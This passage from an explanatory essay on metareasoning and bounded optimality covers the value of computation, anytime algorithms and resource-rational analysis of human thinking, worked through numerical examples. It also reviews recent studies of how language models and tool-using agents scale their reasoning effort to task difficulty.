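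Bounded optimality doesn't assume unlimited computing power, but it still requires the designer to have a single probability distribution p(E) over everything the agent might face. Das gives the example of an agent that must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns after each one whether it was right. Even when the limits on its computing power are specified exactly, no known learning method is clearly best across all subjects. Das concludes that designers should use the best program they know and test it on realistic problems. Comparing two programs on the same machine and the same problems is much easier than proving that one of them is the best possible.

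The reply that design happens only once is weaker for agents that keep learning. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent whose program is too small for a stable best design will have to rewrite that program as it becomes obsolete. The agent then has to design its own program with the same limited computing power it needs for acting.

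## Deciding how much to think before acting

A program that already has an answer can act on it or keep working. More work may lead to a better action, but it takes time and computing power. Researchers call the problem of making this choice well *metareasoning*. In 1968 James Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed solving it with decision theory, as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2014). On their approach, each computation is itself an action with a value. If the agent will act as soon as computation c is finished, that value is the expected improvement in its choice minus the cost of the delay:

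$$\text{VOC}(c)=E\big[\max_a \mu_a(\text{after }c)\big]-\max_a \mu_a(\text{now})-\text{cost}(c)$$

Here μ_a is the agent's estimate of the expected utility of action a. This is the value of information again, except that the information comes from the agent's own thinking.

Suppose a game program must choose between two moves, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Move A wins half the time. The program has no information about move B and treats every chance of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so B also has an expected utility of 0.5. Before it moves, the program can simulate one game that starts with B.

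1. With probability 1/2 the simulated game is a win. B's estimated chance rises to 2/3, and the program plays B.
2. With probability 1/2 it is a loss. B's estimated chance falls to 1/3, and the program plays A.
3. The expected utility with the simulation is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × ½ = 0.583.

The simulation improves the choice by 0.083 on average, so it is worth running if the time it takes reduces utility by less than that. If A instead won 70% of the time, the program would play A even after a simulated win for B, so running the simulation would waste time.

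The value of thinking about one option depends on the other options available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option X is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option Y is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the value of either subtracts 0.2 from the program's total utility. If a third option is worth 0, the program should examine X first, because Y already looks best and would remain the best choice even if it turned out to be worth 0.25. If the third option is worth 1, the program should examine Y first, because it can switch to the third option if Y turns out to be worth 0.25.

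Many programs that play Go chose their simulations with bandit algorithms, which are designed for an agent that receives a real reward on every trial. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model because a simulated loss takes only computing time. Bandit algorithms therefore simulate weak-looking moves too rarely, and they also have no rule for when to stop simulating. Methods based on the value of computation chose better moves in Go than bandit algorithms did, and they also did better on single decisions.

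### The regress and the one-step rule

In principle, an agent can treat its thinking as a Markov decision process, in which the states are its beliefs and the actions are computations or stopping. *Learning to select computations* (2017) formulates the problem this way and includes in a computation's value the benefit of the further computations it makes possible. Solving such a process exactly leads to the same endless regress as metalevel rationality, because choosing computations also takes computation. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that some metareasoning can still be better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly.

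Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald stop the regress by having the program assume that it will act after at most one more computation, so it needs only the formula above. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), they acknowledge that this assumption is untenable in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that used the same method of evaluating positions, while examining significantly fewer positions.

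The one-step rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. If A wins 70% of the time, one simulated win for B is not enough to change the choice, but two would raise B's estimated chance to 0.75. The probability of two wins in a row is 1/3, so the expected improvement is 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.017. The program runs the second simulation only if the first is a win, so it runs 1.5 on average. The plan is worth following if each simulation reduces utility by less than 0.011, but under the one-step rule the program would not start it if there were any reduction at all.

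Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never errs in the opposite direction, by continuing to think when the best policy would stop. From this they derive an upper limit on how long the best policy can run. If A wins with known probability λ and each simulation reduces utility by c, the limit is λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 39 when λ is 0.7 and c is 0.005.

Other problems have no such limit. On average, the best policy never loses more utility by thinking than perfect information would add, but in a particular case it can. Suppose A wins half the time and B wins either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal odds. Learning which is true would add 0.083 to expected utility. If each simulation of B lowers utility by 0.005, the program should continue as long as its simulated wins and losses differ by no more than one. After nine wins and nine losses, it has lost 0.09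 and can't regain it, but the odds on B are the same as at the start, so it should run another simulation.

### Anytime algorithms

Metareasoning is easier if the program can stop at any moment and still have a usable answer. An anytime algorithm finds a rough answer quickly and improves it for as long as it runs. A chess program can do this by searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move from the deepest search it has finished. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for controlling anytime algorithms and recommends these algorithms for tasks like real-time diagnosis and robot control, where computing the best answer is infeasible or not worthwhile.

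The main tool is a performance profile, a curve that shows the expected quality of the answer after each amount of running time. A designer can estimate it by running the algorithm on sample problems. Suppose a route planner's answer is worth 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) points after t seconds, and each second of delay subtracts 5 points. The planner should stop when the slope of the curve, 50e^(−t/2), falls to 5, because after that it loses more points to delay than it gains from a better route. This happens after 4.6 seconds, when the route is worth 90 points and the net value is 67. If each second of delay subtracts 10 points, the planner should stop after 3.2 seconds with a route worth 80.

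Many systems combine several anytime algorithms and must also divide their time among them. Suppose a robot has 6 seconds to look around and plan a path. The quality of its map after s seconds of looking is 1 − e^(−s), the quality of its planning after p seconds is 1 − e^(−p/3), and the quality of the final path is the product of the two. An equal split gives a path quality of 0.60. The best split, about 2.2 seconds of looking and 3.8 of planning, gives 0.64.

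A profile is an average, so it may be a poor guide to a particular problem. A program can also monitor its own progress and stop early if its answer is no longer improving, but monitoring takes time too.

### People as resource-rational agents

Psychologists have applied the same idea to human thought. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining how people think as the best use of limited mental resources. A researcher specifies the problem, the available mental operations and the resources each one uses. The researcher then finds the strategy with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses, compares it with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two differ. This method resembles bounded optimality, applied to the human mind instead of a machine. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*,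 describe applications to planning, choosing between mental strategies and deciding when to stop trying to remember something.

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested a central prediction on more than 12 million games from the site Lichess. Each player has a limited time for the whole game, ten minutes in one common setting, and loses if it runs out. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking would help in each position. They measured the difference in quality between the move it chose after looking one step ahead and the move it chose after looking 15 steps ahead.

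Players thought for longer in positions where the benefit of thinking was greater. This relationship was stronger among better players, and when the researchers considered only the information a player had at the time. This is evidence that people think for longer when it helps more, but not that they think for the right amount of time. Stockfish is an imperfect stand-in for a human player, since it predicts only 35% to 40% of human moves.

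A common objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher who can freely choose the penalty for delay can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Suppose the route planner's curve describes a person. Stopping after 2 seconds is optimal if the penalty is 18.4 points a second, and stopping after 8 seconds is optimal if it is 0.9. Observing when a person stops therefore cannot test the theory unless something else determines the penalty.

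The chess study partly answers this objection. Russek and colleagues note that most earlier work assumed a cost instead of measuring one. They measured the cost of using up clock time, and a simple model based on that cost qualitatively reproduced the pattern of thinking times. Another answer is to estimate a person's costs on one task and use them to predict behaviour on another.

Researchers also cannot assume that natural selection has already found the best strategies. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolution would itself have to solve an intractable problem to produce resource-rational minds. The designer of a bounded-optimal program has a similar difficulty. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's mental shortcuts to be perfectly resource-rational, and their method can still be useful if people are only approximately so.

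### A price for departing from a default

Calculating the value of each computation requires a detailed model of how the agent thinks. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a more abstract approach, which uses information theory to measure how far deliberation changes the agent's behaviour. The agent has a default policy q, such as a habit, which gives the probability of each action if it doesn't deliberate. It chooses a new policy p to maximize expected utility minus a price for departing from the default:

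$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The sum on the right is the relative entropy between the two policies, which is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. A larger β means a smaller penalty for deliberation.

To find the best policy, define

$$p^*(a)=\frac{q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$$

Taking logarithms gives U(a) = (1/β)[log(p\*(a)/q(a)) + log Z]. Substituting this for U(a) in the agent's objective turns it into

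$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}$$

The agent's policy p affects only the last term, which subtracts a relative entropy. The relative entropy is smallest, at zero, when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best policy. Under p\*, the probability of each action is proportional to its default probability multiplied by the exponential of β times its utility.

Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0. The table shows how often the agent takes the better one.

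| β | Default of 50% for the better action | Default of 10% for the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

As β grows, the agent approaches an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. At β = 1 with an even default, always taking the better action scores only 0.31, because departing that far from the default incurs a penalty of 0.69. The best policy by this standard chooses randomly between the actions and scores 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes such "soft policies" as a general result of balancing expected utility against an information penalty.

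The approach avoids the regress only because it leaves out how the agent finds its policy. The penalty depends on how far the agent's behaviour moves from its default, not on how much work the change takes. If the default is an even chance for both, guessing whether a 600-digit number is prime carries the same penalty as guessing whether 7 is. An hour of thought that confirms the default carries no penalty. The objection about freely chosen penalties also applies here. If someone takes the better of two actions 80% of the time, β = 1.39 fits exactly. The theory becomes testable when one value of β has to fit many choices.

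### Does a language model's reasoning match the task?

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and longer chains take more time and money. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked whether models adapt this reasoning to the task without training that penalizes longer reasoning. They wrote 3,000 puzzles, each with a table of trials and 3 to 16 candidate variables. The model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome under a given logical rule. It could check one pair of variables at a time or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that a trial ruled out. Checking pairs requires less memory, but the number of pairs grows from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

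The researchers tested two DeepSeek and two Qwen models and classified their strategies using another model, which agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 100 answers. With few variables, the models mostly checked pairs, and with more variables they used elimination more often. They switched less often, or hardly at all, under "exclusive or" and its opposite, where each trial rules out fewer possibilities. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, wrote steadily more text as the number of variables and trials grew. R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate, while DeepSeek V3's accuracy soon fell towards chance when it had to answer without reasoning.

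Hu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that resource rationality emerges without an explicit reward for saving computation, but their data support a weaker conclusion. Any method that works through every trial will produce more text when there are more trials, whether or not it weighs the benefits of more computation against the drawbacks. The study did not penalize models for using tokens, the small units of text they read and write, or test whether a larger penalty would make them stop earlier. The number of variables and trials also accounted for only a small part of the variation in strategy, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that longer reasoning might reflect limits on how well a model keeps track of intermediate results.

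Developers can instead penalize long reasoning during training. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues in which the reward for a chain of reasoning is the increase in the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. With a penalty of 0.005, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 justifies up to 277 tokens of reasoning, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 justifies only 19. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

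### Agents that overspend on simple tasks

Agents that use tools can also waste effort by reading files and running searches they don't need. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, give the example of an agent that spends several minutes studying a website's whole structure before replacing one icon. They compared policies on 121 simulated code edits, ranging from changes in one file to changes across a whole project. Every policy could make an edit once it had seen the relevant text, so the policies differed only in what they looked at. They measured effort by combining time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full.

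| Policy | Edits completed | Average cost | Files read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 | 8.5 |
| Fixed loop of search, edit and test | 66.9% | 17.2 | 0 |
| Read what a search finds, then follow its links | 100% | 22.1 | 2.0 |
| Estimate, execute, expand | 100% | 18.6 | 0.7 |

The last row shows Yin and Feng's own policy, which estimates how large the task is, tries the smallest plan that might work and widens its search only if a check fails. The lowest-cost sufficient plan would have averaged 11.7. Removing the initial estimate raised the policy's cost to 22.2. When the policy couldn't widen its search, it failed on the 18 tasks whose wording made them look simpler than they were. When Yin and Feng rewrote the instructions to defeat the estimation rules, the full policy still completed every edit, and its cost rose by only 9%.

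Yin and Feng designed the policy of reading everything as an extreme case, so comparing theirs with it exaggerates the benefit. Their policy saved 16% against the adaptive policy in the third row, and the adaptive policy was cheaper on project-wide edits. The simulation also cannot show how much deployed agents read unnecessarily. In a separate test, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, edited a real software library and still read more than it needed to, though the excess was smaller than in the simulation.

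*Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026) proposes an agent that simulates possible results before each tool call to estimate how much each tool would reduce its uncertainty. The agent then subtracts a penalty for delay and network load, and stops when no call has a positive net value. In simulations of emergency diagnosis and network security, it beat agents that ignored delay and load by 36 points of patient health and 33 points of system integrity, respectively, with no loss of accuracy. Better stopping rules alone recovered at most 4 points of patient health, so most of the gain in patient health came from choosing tools that were faster and put less load on the network.

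Di Gioia's agent assigns value to any reduction in uncertainty, even one that could not change its action. In the game with a 70% chance of winning with A, it would assign some value to simulating B once, although the program would play A whatever the result. The agent also uses a one-step rule, which gives no weight to later calls. Giving them weight made no difference in the medical simulation, but it might where several calls are useful only together. The test with a real language model was only an illustration, so it does not show whether the gains carry over.

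*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) predicts that agents that divide a fixed budget flexibly among observing, acting and deliberating will outperform those on a fixed schedule. Csaky has not tested this, and says it would be wrong if a well-tuned fixed schedule did just as well. In that case, the resources used in deciding how to think would have cancelled out the benefit.
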